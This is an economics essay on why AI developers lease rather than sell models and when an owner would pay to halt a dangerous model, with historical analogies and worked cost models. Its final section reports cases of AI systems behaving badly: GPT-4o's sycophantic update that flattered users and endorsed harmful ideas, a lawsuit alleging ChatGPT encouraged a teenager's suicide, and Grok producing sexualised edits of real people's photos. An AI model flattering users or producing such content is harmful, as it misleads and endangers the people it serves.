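Some makers of machines refused to sell them, even though a buyer such as a shoe factory couldn't mass-produce copies. *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) gives a reason unrelated to copying. Once the only seller of a long-lasting machine has sold to the customers who will pay the most, it gains by cutting the price and selling to the rest. The first customers expect the price cut, so they wait for it instead of buying at the higher price.

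Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) turned the argument into a two-period model, and the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* work through its mathematics. For example, suppose that 1,000 factories could each use one machine, which lasts two years and costs nothing to make. The value of a year's use varies across the factories, spread evenly from $0 to $1,000.

If the maker leases the machine, it earns the most by charging $500 a year. The 500 factories that value the machine at $500 or more will rent one, and the maker earns $250,000 a year, or $500,000 over two years.

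A maker that sells its machines would like to sell 500 in the first year at $1,000 each, which also comes to $500,000. But 500 factories would still have no machine, and the maker could then earn another $62,500 by selling to half of them at $250 each. So a factory that values a year's use at $500 would rather wait and pay $250 than pay $1,000 now.

If the maker sells its machines, it earns the most by selling 400 at $900 in the first year and 300 at $300 in the second. The least keen of the first 400 buyers values a year's use at $600. By waiting until the second year, it could get $600 worth of use for $300, a gain of $300, so it will pay at most $900 for two years' use worth $1,200. The maker earns $450,000 in total, a tenth less than it would from leasing. Leasing removes the temptation to cut the price in the second year, because the keenest customers are still renting and would pay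 the lower price too.

In Coase's version, the good lasts forever and the seller can change its price very quickly, so competition from its own future sales drives the price down to cost. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) lists his other remedies, including making the good less durable and offering buyers their money back.

Economists have found many exceptions. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, showed that the main conclusions can fail if there are only a few buyers. Suppose there are two, who value a year's use at $1,000 and $400. The first knows that the price won't fall until it has bought, so it has no reason to wait. The maker can sell to the first buyer for $2,000 and then to the second for $400, while leasing would earn at most $2,000.

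A likely competitor also weakens the case for leasing. *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry* (Bucovetsky and Chilton, 1986) found that a monopolist facing one does best to rent out some machines and sell others. If it owned every machine in use, a price war would reduce the value of all of them, so a newcomer could expect it not to start one. Google and OpenAI do something similar, though probably for other reasons, when they publish the weights of some smaller models and lease out their best ones.

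Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, doubts that the pricing problem is common, since a seller can often promise in a contract not to cut its price, or earn a reputation for keeping it steady. He thinks a similar problem is more likely with new products, because a company cannot easily promise not to invent something better. This applies well to AI, since a bank that paid $10 million for a copy of a model's weights would worry that the developer might release a better model six months later. If the bank leased the model instead, it could switch to the new one, and the developer would bear the old model's loss in value.

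Arrow's reason for leasing is still the stronger one for AI. Unlike the buyer of a shoe machine, who can resell only that machine, the buyer of a model's weights could copy them and supply the whole market. A contract could forbid this, but the developer would have to find out who had broken it.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

The Chamberlens, a family who practised medicine in London, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century and sold only their own services. One of them, probably Peter Chamberlen the elder, devised the instrument around 1600. It had two separate curved blades that could grip a baby's head and draw it out when labour had stopped. Surgeons at the time often had to remove the child with hooks, which killed it if it was still alive. According to later accounts, the family brought the forceps in a large closed box, sent the relatives out of the room and blindfolded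 the mother.

The family's customers paid for a delivery without seeing the instrument, much as AI customers pay for answers without seeing the model's weights. The family hid the instrument because a competent smith could have copied it after one good look.

In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris, reportedly for 10,000 crowns, and met the problem Arrow described three centuries later. François Mauriceau, the leading French obstetrician, wanted proof first and chose a patient with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen worked behind a closed door for three hours and failed. The woman died soon afterwards, and Chamberlen did not sell the secret.

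Chamberlen later sold a secret to a practitioner in Amsterdam, where doctors charged one another for it for decades. Two Dutch doctors bought the secret and published it in 1753, revealing that it was a single lever. Historians disagree about whether Chamberlen had cheated the first buyer, who had no way to check.

By then other people had the real instrument. The surgeon Jean Palfyn showed a similar one in Paris in the early 1720s, and English doctors published descriptions of forceps in the 1730s. In 1813 the family's own set turned up under the floor of a house in Essex where a family member had lived.

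Money was clearly a motive, since Hugh Chamberlen offered to end the secrecy for a price. He also wrote, in the preface to a book he translated, that publishing the method would hurt his father and brothers, who made their living from it. The secrecy mostly harmed mothers and babies whom the family never attended. Nobody can say how many deaths it caused, partly because forceps were dangerous when used by unskilled people.

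The secret lasted so long partly because only a few relatives knew it. A frontier AI developer has thousands of employees, many of whom will later work for a competitor.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, uses computers to find and trade on small patterns in market prices. It started its Medallion fund in 1988, stopped taking money from new outside investors in 1993, and had paid out the last of the existing ones by 2005. Since then the fund has been almost entirely for the firm's own people. In his history of the firm, the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts the fund's average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 per cent before fees and 39 per cent after.

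The fund probably closed to outsiders because a trading pattern can absorb only so much money before the trades themselves move the price. Fear of exposure is a weaker explanation, since outside investors saw their returns but never the code, and so had little to leak. Suppose the fund's patterns earn $6.6 billion a year however much money it puts into them. With $10 billion invested, the fund earns 66 per cent. If outsiders add another $10 billion, everyone earns 33 per cent, and the staff have given away half of the profit in return for fees. A developer short of chips is in a similar position, because serving customers takes chips it could use itself.

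Renaissance guards its methods, and its main worry is the one Arrow raised, that departing staff will take what they know with them. In 2003 it sued two researchers who had left and the rival firm that had hired them.

In 2005 Renaissance Technologies, the firm that runs the Medallion fund, opened a different fund to outsiders, which used slower strategies that could absorb far more money. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 per cent, while the outsiders' fund lost about a fifth of its value. A developer that kept its best model for its own work and leased out a weaker one would be doing much the same. The outsiders knew about Medallion and roughly how well it did, and many invested in the other fund anyway, perhaps because of Medallion's reputation.

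### United Shoe Machinery and IBM

United Shoe Machinery, formed by a merger in 1899, came to supply more than three-quarters of the American market for shoe-making machines. According to *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990), by the time of the government's decisive lawsuit, which began in 1947, United offered 178 of its 342 types of machine only on lease, including the most important ones.

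The leases ran for ten years. They required customers to use each machine to its full capacity, and United enforced this clause when customers gave the work to a competitor's machine. A customer who returned a machine early had to pay part of the remaining rent if a rival's machine was replacing it, but not if another United machine was.

After a 121-day trial, Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled in 1953 that the leases made it harder for competitors to enter the market. He ordered United to offer its machines for sale. It could still lease them, but for no more than five years at a time and without the full-capacity clause. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1954. The government later returned to court for stronger measures, and United agreed in 1969 to sell enough of its business to cut its market share to a third.

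IBM, which leased out its computers, accepted a settlement in 1956 that required it to offer them for sale as well. Most customers kept renting. Early computers were expensive and soon out of date, which gave many customers good reason to leave the risk of owning them with IBM. Wiley and colleagues point out that a monopolist can also comply with such an order but set the sale price so high that everyone continues to lease.

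They think Wyzanski was wrong to condemn leasing itself, because a customer on a short lease can change supplier more easily than one who has bought a machine. They also think a maker that depends on next month's rent has more reason to keep quality up than one that has already sold the machine. Both points apply to AI, since most customers can leave a developer at short notice. United's ten-year terms and return charges have no close equivalent in an ordinary AI subscription.

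Wiley and colleagues mention in a footnote that leasing can also make it harder for customers to take a machine apart, which protects the lead of an inventor without a patent. This protection was limited for shoe machinery, which stood on the customer's factory floor. A leased AI model runs in a data centre that the customer never enters, so leasing does much more to keep it secret.

### The Xerox 914

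Chester Carlson patented the process behind the modern photocopier in 1942. A small company called Haloid, later renamed Xerox, spent years turning it into an office machine, the 914, which it presented in September 1959. Customers leased it for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies. Further copies cost 4 cents each, and customers could cancel with 15 days' notice.

Users reportedly averaged about 2,000 copies a day. In a month of 20 working days, that comes to 40,000 copies and a bill of $1,615, or 17 times the basic rent. The company's revenue rose from about $33 million in 1959 to more than $500 million in 1966.

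The meter on the machine let Xerox charge heavy users much more than light ones. This is difficult with an outright sale, because a customer who gets a low price can resell to one who would have paid more. Leasing prevented resale and also let offices try an unfamiliar machine without risking much money. AI developers that charge by the token get the same two advantages, whether or not they have anything to keep secret.

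Xerox relied heavily on patents, which meant publishing much about how its machines worked. Carlson's original patent ran out in 1959, but the company held many later ones, and IBM did not release a competing plain-paper copier until 1970. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, reached a settlement with Xerox that listed the company's lease-only policy among its antitrust violations and made it license its patents to competitors. Xerox had kept rivals out for a decade with a technique anyone could read about, so a large excess return doesn't always depend on secrecy.

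### Why some owners publish

AI companies published much of their research in the 2010s, so profit does not always favour secrecy. Bostrom mentions that a company can benefit from doing research even if everyone can use the results, because it has a head start while others catch up and its staff learn to understand and apply other people's discoveries. A software firm can also give away a program and charge for advice on using it, which it is well placed to provide because it wrote the program.

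Openness helps a company hire researchers, because they publish partly to show future employers how good they are. The best young researchers have the most to gain from publishing. The company can still patent the results, because a patent doesn't stop anyone from writing about an invention.

None of this applied to the Chamberlens, who trained their own sons. Renaissance had to compete with universities for mathematicians and physicists, but it could offer them a share in Medallion to make up for not publishing. When Bostrom wrote, the chance to publish was one of the main attractions that an AI laboratory could offer. Frontier developers can now offer valuable shares in the company, much as Renaissance offered shares in its fund. A researcher whose shares are worth millions probably minds secrecy less, so rising valuations may have weakened one of the best commercial reasons for openness.

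Bostrom also distinguishes one company's decision to publish from a rule that makes every company publish. A company that publishes alone helps its rivals and may get nothing back. If all companies had to publish, it would also learn from its rivals, and fewer teams would waste time on work that others had already done. But each company would earn less from its own discoveries and might spend less on research. He found no general answer to which effect is larger.

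### Which case is AI most like?

The table compares the older techniques with a frontier AI model. Its entries are rough judgements, especially for how quickly each technique dates.

| Technique | Cost of copying | Does use reveal the method? | Does it improve itself? | How fast it dates | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric forceps | Very low | Yes, to anyone who sees them | No | Over centuries | Very little |
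| Medallion's trading methods | Low for someone with the code and data | Slightly, through its trades | Partly, as it gathers more data | Often within months or years | Billions of dollars, up to a limit |
| United's shoe machines | High | Yes, if a customer takes one apart | No | Over decades | A large factory |
| IBM's early computers | High | Partly | Slightly, as a design tool | Within a few years | Factories and a large sales force |
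| Xerox 914 | High | Yes, and patents describe it | No | Within several years | Factories and a fleet of machines |
| Frontier AI model | Almost nothing with the weights, billions of dollars without | Partly, through its answers | Increasingly, by doing AI research | Within months | Tens to hundreds of billions of dollars |

These techniques are famous because their owners profited from them. Few people write about trade secrets that competitors worked out within a year, so these examples probably make secrecy look more profitable than it usually is.

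Frontier developers' way of earning money most resembles Xerox's. Like Xerox, they charge by use, keep ownership of an expensive system and make it easy for a new customer to start. Xerox could rely on patents to keep competitors out, while AI developers depend much more on secrecy and on staying ahead. Xerox also had to build and deliver a machine for each new office, which took time and gave customers something to inspect, but an AI developer can serve a new customer within seconds if it has spare chips.

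AI developers are closer to Renaissance in what they hide. Both run a secret process on their own computers, show outsiders only the results, and have the most to fear from staff who leave. But Renaissance loses profit when it lets more money into Medallion, whereas an AI developer with enough chips can serve many more customers without making the model's answers any worse. Medallion is therefore weak evidence that developers will close their best models to the public. It would be better evidence if the most profitable use of a model were something like trading.

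Of these techniques, the forceps are the most like a model's weights in how easily a rival could copy them. The Chamberlens kept control the way AI developers do, by selling the service and hiding the tool. Their secret could last for a century because the instrument hardly needed to change, whereas a frontier developer whose methods stood still for a year would have little left worth hiding. The developer needs each secret only until its next model is ready, which makes secrets easier to keep but means it must constantly pay for new ones.

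The older techniques did little to help invent their successors. The 914 copier could reproduce an engineer's drawings, but the engineer had to improve the design. If AI models do a growing share of AI research, a developer with a better secret model may find the next improvement sooner, so its lead could grow instead of fading. But rivals' models also speed up their research, so rivals may rediscover a secret method faster than the forceps-makers of the 1720s did. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how far ahead the leader's in-house models are, which outsiders can't easily measure.

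## What does an owner lose by turning a profitable system off?

When a developer stops leasing out a model, its income from that model ends the same day, but many of its bills keep arriving. Customers may find another supplier, and rivals go on improving their own models. On the other side is the harm that the model might do if it kept running. A developer that cares only about its own money will stop only if

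chance of harm × owner's loss > forgone profit + continuing costs + lasting loss

- Chance of harm is the amount by which stopping makes the harm less likely.
- Owner's loss is what the harm would cost the owner itself in damages, fines, lost sales and a lower share price. It leaves out what happens to everyone else.
- Forgone profit is what the model would have earned during the stop.
- Continuing costs are the bills the owner has to pay even while the model is off, such as salaries and rent for chips.
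- Lasting loss is the value of the customers and the lead that the owner doesn't get back when it restarts.

Forgone profit alone can understate what an owner loses by closing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it had no profit to forgo. But if it had closed for the quarter and its $17.5 billion of expenses had continued, it would have lost the full $17.5 billion. That is $17.0 billion worse than its actual result, and the difference is its revenue. In general, forgone profit plus continuing costs equals lost revenue minus any costs the owner saves by closing.

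### A 90-day halt

Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $184 million a day, so a 90-day halt would have cost $16.6 billion if it saved no expenses. Suppose that carrying on brings a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of harm, roughly two-thirds of America's annual economic output, and that a 90-day halt would remove the danger. Society's expected loss from carrying on is $200 billion, twelve times the cost of the halt. But Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. Its expected loss from carrying on is therefore only $15 billion, less than the cost of the halt, so it carries on.

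Now suppose the company can move its customers to an older, safer model and keep 90 per cent of its revenue. Turning the system off then costs about $1.7 billion, and the company does it. With a 1 per cent risk, it would do so as long as it could keep at least about a tenth of its revenue.

The owner will take a measure if the risk exceeds the measure's cost divided by the value of the company, whereas society would want the owner to take it if the risk exceeds that cost divided by the $20 trillion of harm.

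| Measure, for 90 days | Cost to the owner | Owner acts if the risk is above | Society would act if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | $16.6 billion | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Full halt that also lowers the company's value by 5% for good | $91.6 billion | 6.1% | 0.08% |
| Return to an older model that keeps 90% of revenue | $1.7 billion | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| Refusing requests that bring in 5% of revenue | $0.8 billion | 0.06% | 0.004% |

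With cheaper measures, the owner acts at a lower level of risk but still tolerates about 13 times as much as society would. The gap is much wider in the second row because when customers leave for good, the owner loses their money but society as a whole does not, since they spend it with another supplier.

Small changes can reverse the result for the full halt. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. At that value, its expected loss would be $17.5 billion and it would stop. The illustration also assumes that the owner is indifferent between paying $15 billion for certain and running a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. Founders with most of their wealth in one company would probably be more cautious. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies might be too, since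 $20 trillion of harm would also damage its other holdings.

Two other simplifications matter more. The calculation assumes the owner saves no money during the halt, and the first row leaves out any lasting loss.

### Bills that continue during a halt

Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If Anthropic could return the chips it uses for this for 90 days without paying for them, a full halt would cost about $14 billion, and the owner in the illustration would stop.

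Anthropic's contracts mostly prevent this. In a 10 November amendment to its prospectus, the company put its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Mowshowitz had put the total at roughly $800 billion two weeks earlier. Of the new total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, or about $194 million a day, slightly more than the company was earning. These bills are the reason the company could save so little of the $16.6 billion in lost revenue, not an additional loss.

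Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Both contracts run for years, so if the minimum applies to the whole term, Anthropic could make up for 90 idle days by using more capacity later. It can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered.

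Anthropic would save little on chips during a short halt, even with a contract it can end early. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for chips until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a 90-day halt, it would still pay about $3.75 billion, and it would lose the chips just as it wanted to restart. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

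Idle chips are still valuable when chips are scarce. A developer could use them for research that doesn't involve the dangerous model, or rent them to someone else if its contracts allow. It could also let some of its short-term chip rentals expire. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such rentals in the third quarter, and avoiding a third of that would be enough to make the owner in the illustration turn the system off.

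A company must pay some bills whether or not it keeps a model running. Those bills alone are no reason to keep the model running, but if they are large, a company without income may be unable to pay them. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements and endanger its access to computing power.

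Anthropic could survive a 90-day halt. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. That would cover about two years of expenses at the third-quarter rate, though that period would shrink as more of its commitments fall due. Amodei has said that the company plans for unusually slow growth so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints, and the same reserves would help to pay for a halt. A halt would be harder for OpenAI. Without any revenue, its adjusted loss for the third quarter would have been nearly $21 billion instead of $10.9 billion, and it might have had to ask investors for the difference during a safety scare.

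Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before boards approve a launch, they have the finance chief calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. The calculation would include continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on the company's cash and staff pay. Knowing these figures in advance lets a board set money aside. Otherwise, it may find during an emergency that it can't afford to follow its own safety rules.

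### Customers and the lead

Most of Anthropic's value at its offer price depended on growth that investors expected years later. One per cent of that value is $15 billion, almost as much as 90 days of revenue. If a halt made investors only slightly less confident about the company's future, its value could fall by far more than the income it lost while the model was off.

Businesses that depend on AI every day would quickly have to replace a model that was turned off. A software company whose programmers use Claude all day can't wait three months, so it would connect its tools to a rival's model. Once it had tested the new model and retrained its staff, it would have less reason to come back. Anthropic has been moving large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments, and Kahn reports that it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June. But a supplier that switches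 off its product will probably struggle to make customers pay those minimums.

Falling even slightly behind seems to slow a developer's growth. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to models that compared less well with its rivals', although he also mentions other explanations, such as a seasonal dip in demand. Revenue still grew by 47 per cent, so this is weak evidence that customers leave quickly. We can also infer little from it about a halt, which would leave customers with no model at all. After the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift away.

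Customers' dependence also makes a halt cost society more. Suppose customers had no substitute and would pay ten times what Anthropic charges. A 90-day halt would then cost society about $166 billion instead of $16.6 billion. Society should accept the halt only if the risk was above 0.83 per cent, which is close to the owner's threshold of 1.1 per cent. If customers have a good substitute, they lose little from a halt, but the owner loses them to the substitute. The owner's interests therefore differ most from society's when customers can easily switch.

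A developer that stops using a model in-house may lose its lead. If models double the speed of its research, then in 90 days without them it does 90 days of work, while a similar rival that keeps using its models does 180. Rijo reports that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If that is right, a developer now stands to lose more by stopping internal use than it did before, though the loss would not show up in the next quarter's revenue.

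### Why the owner can ignore most of the harm

In the illustration, keeping the system running has an expected cost of $200 billion. The owner bears $15 billion of this, and other people bear the rest. If the victims of an AI accident could not prove which model caused it, the developer might pay nothing, however rich it was.

But even if a court could trace every dollar of damage, it could not collect more than the developer owns. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay what it owes its victims. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this changes behaviour before any accident happens. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they own. An electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage,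 because it can lose only $100 million.

Shavell concluded that such owners run risks that they should not run at all, and take too little care over the ones they do run. In his model, an owner spends an amount x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

An owner with assets y, where y is less than L, has only y to lose. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises

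x + p(x) × y

and therefore takes less care. For example, suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the 1 per cent risk in the illustration. It would save society an expected $100 billion but the owner only $7.5 billion, so the owner wouldn't pay for it.

This example assumes that the owner must pay for any accident it causes. Shavell found that the problem is less severe if the owner pays only when it has been careless. If the $10 billion measure counts as proper care, an owner that adopts it owes nothing even if the accident happens. The measure then saves the owner the whole $15 billion, so it is worth buying. But a court has to decide what counts as proper care, which is hard when AI developers disagree about what is safe.

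A small company has even less to lose. A startup worth $10 billion running the same model would have an expected loss of $100 million, so it would stop only if stopping cost less than that. Anthropic could probably pay for an accident that did $100 billion of damage, so for it the cap matters mainly in very rare, enormous disasters. Insurance is unlikely to cover these. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that even the whole insurance industry may not have "sufficient capacity".

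Shavell (2005) again found that people with too few assets engage in harmful activities too often. His model describes individuals, but he expected many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

Economists have also found conditions under which judgment-proof owners take too much care. A ruinous accident would have taken the money an owner spent on safety anyway, so safety effectively costs the owner slightly less than it spends. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that owners can't take too much care if care reduces only the size of the harm and not its probability. Stopping a model mainly reduces the probability, so the effect is possible here. But with a 1 per cent chance of ruin, it lowers the effective cost of safety by at most 1 per cent, which is far too little to offset a thirteenfold gap.

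### Knowing the risk and going ahead anyway

Shareholders have only their shares at stake in Shavell's kind of calculation. The people who run a company may also want to avoid human extinction, but AI Impacts argues that knowing about the risk is not a reliable safeguard. Someone who cares about humanity may still go ahead if their action adds only a little to the risk and benefits them a lot. In one of its examples, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human for $10,000. The customer believes that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, but hires the AI to save $9,900 because their own choice makes almost no difference.

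AI Impacts adds that the harm may be decades away, that people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now, and that many claim not to care about humanity's long-run survival.

Suppose 40 people each decide whether to release a model, and each release adds a separate 0.5 per cent chance of human extinction. Each person values humanity's future at ten times their own career, and would lose that career by calling off the release. Deciding alone, each compares the loss of a whole career with an expected loss of a twentieth of one (0.5 per cent of ten), and releases the model. If all 40 do this, the chance of extinction reaches about 18 per cent, so each person has an expected loss of 1.8 careers in exchange for keeping one. They would all have been better off under a rule that stopped everybody, even though none of them was ignorant or unusually selfish.

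The result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Anyone who valued humanity's future more than 200 times as much as their career would refuse to release the model. So would someone who stood to lose only a bonus worth a thirtieth of their career. People with children may well value the future that highly, and executives often keep their jobs after delaying a product. AI Impacts therefore shows that someone aware of the danger might still go ahead, but not that most people would.

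Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. The company still raised money to build more of it. This fits AI Impacts' argument, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger would be greater if less careful companies were in the lead.

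### When rivals carry on

A halt achieves less if customers move to an equally dangerous model. Suppose 60 per cent of the risk moves to a rival with them. Stopping then reduces the chance of disaster by only 0.4 percentage points, from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. That reduction is worth $6 billion to the owner, far less than the $16.6 billion it would give up. It is worth $80 billion to society, which would still want the halt.

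Turning a system off protects its owner from some kinds of harm more than others. If a court can trace an accident to one company, an owner that has turned its system off no longer has to fear being held liable, whatever its rivals do. But if a disaster would ruin every company's business, or kill everyone, turning the system off gives the owner little protection as long as rivals keep running theirs.

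If all developers stopped together, customers couldn't switch to a competitor and no developer would lose its lead. A developer can therefore favour an industry-wide halt and still refuse to stop alone. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, R&D World reported. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

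This position is reasonable if the danger really would move to rivals. It is also convenient for a company that wants to carry on, and the company gives up nothing by supporting a general halt while one is unlikely. Anthropic's policy includes a check on such reasoning. Sharma notes that if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk others already pose, both its board and a separate trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

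### Uncertain evidence and short pauses

An owner can calculate the revenue it would lose to within a few per cent, but the chance of disaster is mostly guesswork. If half of a company's experts put that chance at 0.1 per cent and the other half at 5 per cent, the average is about 2.6 per cent, and the owner in the illustration should stop. But executives who would rather continue can choose to believe the lower estimate, and nobody can easily prove them wrong.

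Even good tests can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in a thousand is dangerous, meaning it would cause the disaster if the owner kept it running. A test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 models, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 9,990 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being dangerous. This is below the owner's threshold of 1.1 per cent, so the owner ignores the alarm.

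A short pause for more testing can be much better than either a full halt or no halt. Suppose the owner stops for a week, at a cost of $1.3 billion, and runs a second, independent test that is as accurate as the first. If the model passes, the risk falls back to 0.1 per cent and the owner restarts it. If the model fails, the risk rises to 7.5 per cent and the owner completes the 90-day halt.

| Choice after the first alarm | Expected cost to the owner |
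|---|---|
| Carry on | $13.4 billion |
| Halt for 90 days | $16.6 billion |
| Pause for a week, test again, then decide | $4.3 billion |

The short pause is therefore worth about $9 billion to an owner that cares only about its own losses. It is worth this much because it gives the owner a 1-in-9 chance of learning something that would change its mind. A real second test would usually be less informative, because two tests built on the same method tend to make the same mistakes. A longer test would also be worth less, because the owner would lose more revenue while it ran. Here the owner could pause for nearly nine weeks before carrying on became the better choice, provided it lost no customers for good.

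### Reasons to stop sooner

Damage to an owner's reputation can cost it more than the harm its system does to society. Suppose that a company worth $1.5 trillion runs an agent that might delete customers' files, with a 20 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage, and that the scandal would lower the company's value by 5 per cent. Society's expected loss is $200 million, but the owner's expected loss in value is $15 billion. The owner therefore has a stronger financial reason to turn the agent off than the harm alone would justify. Reputation is most effective as a deterrent when accidents are fairly likely and easy to trace. It adds no deterrent when a disaster would already cost the owner everything it has.

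Refusing a request can also damage a company's reputation. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere, whatever the courts decide.

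The model might also harm executives and staff, but fear for their own lives may not outweigh the money they would lose from a halt. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a halt lowered the company's value by 5 per cent. American regulators typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, based largely on the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. By that measure, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth a little over $100,000 to an average person. This is only a rough guide, because people who accept tiny risks for money may refuse a larger one at any price.

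Skilled researchers can also threaten to leave. If enough of them resigned because the company ignored a danger, the next model would be late, and a developer that depends on recent models for its revenue would soon lose sales. The threat is most credible from people who can easily find work elsewhere and can already sell their shares. Other employees may prefer to carry on, since a long halt would reduce the value of their shares too.

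Partial stops are usually the cheapest way to reduce the risk, but an owner may choose one when a full halt is needed. Suppose that refusing the most dangerous requests costs $0.8 billion and removes half of the 1 per cent risk. The owner saves an expected $7.5 billion, for a net gain of $6.7 billion. A full halt would save the owner another $7.5 billion in expected losses but cost another $15.8 billion, so the owner chooses the partial stop, even though going further would prevent $100 billion of expected harm to society.

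## What have AI developers done when there was reason to stop?

If owners weigh only their own losses, we would expect them to accept cheap, partial stops quickly and put off expensive ones, even when the danger is serious. AI developers have had enough problems with their models for us to test this prediction. The table lists the main cases from 2025 and 2026, ordered roughly by how much each seems to have cost.

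| Case | What the company stopped | For how long | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A new version of ChatGPT's main model | For good | Nothing, since the previous version came back |
| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | Access to an old model in ChatGPT | For good | A model that 0.1% of users chose each day |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised edits of photographs of real people | Indefinitely | Part of one feature |
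| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Indefinitely | The main service, for fewer than a tenth of users |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training and security tests | Up to several weeks, longer for some | Some new features |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training and research | Two weeks, longer for some | Nothing already on sale |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | The start of training | At least six weeks | Nothing already on sale |

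### Withdrawing an update and retiring a model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* reports that it endorsed harmful ideas. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

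OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May, which Willison (2025) compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off before the launch, but it had released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and people who tried the new version liked it. The wish to please customers therefore helped cause the problem but did little to delay the fix. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users could all keep using it while OpenAI swapped one version for another.

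OpenAI took much longer to remove GPT-4o altogether. In August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and dropped the older model from ChatGPT. Some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. They alleged that the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. Several more families sued in November. OpenAI kept the model available to subscribers until 13 February 2026.

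OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now had the warmth that people missed and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits. Even if that 0.1 per cent had been a million people paying $20 a month, and all had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $240 million a year, a small fraction of its revenue. The retirement was also only partial, because businesses could still pay to use the model through the programming interface for the time being. Users protested again, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people making their own replacements.

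OpenAI restored GPT-4o when subscribers complained and removed it once hardly anybody used it. A company guided by revenue would have done the same, but OpenAI may have brought the model back out of consideration for people who needed time to adjust.

### Restricting a product after harm

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January, X began letting only paying subscribers create images through Grok's account. The British government objected that this only made the abuse a premium service. Within a week, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the British regulator had opened an investigation, and X had announced that it would block such edits of real people for everyone, including subscribers. X first chose a restriction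 that kept its paying customers, and went further only under pressure from governments.

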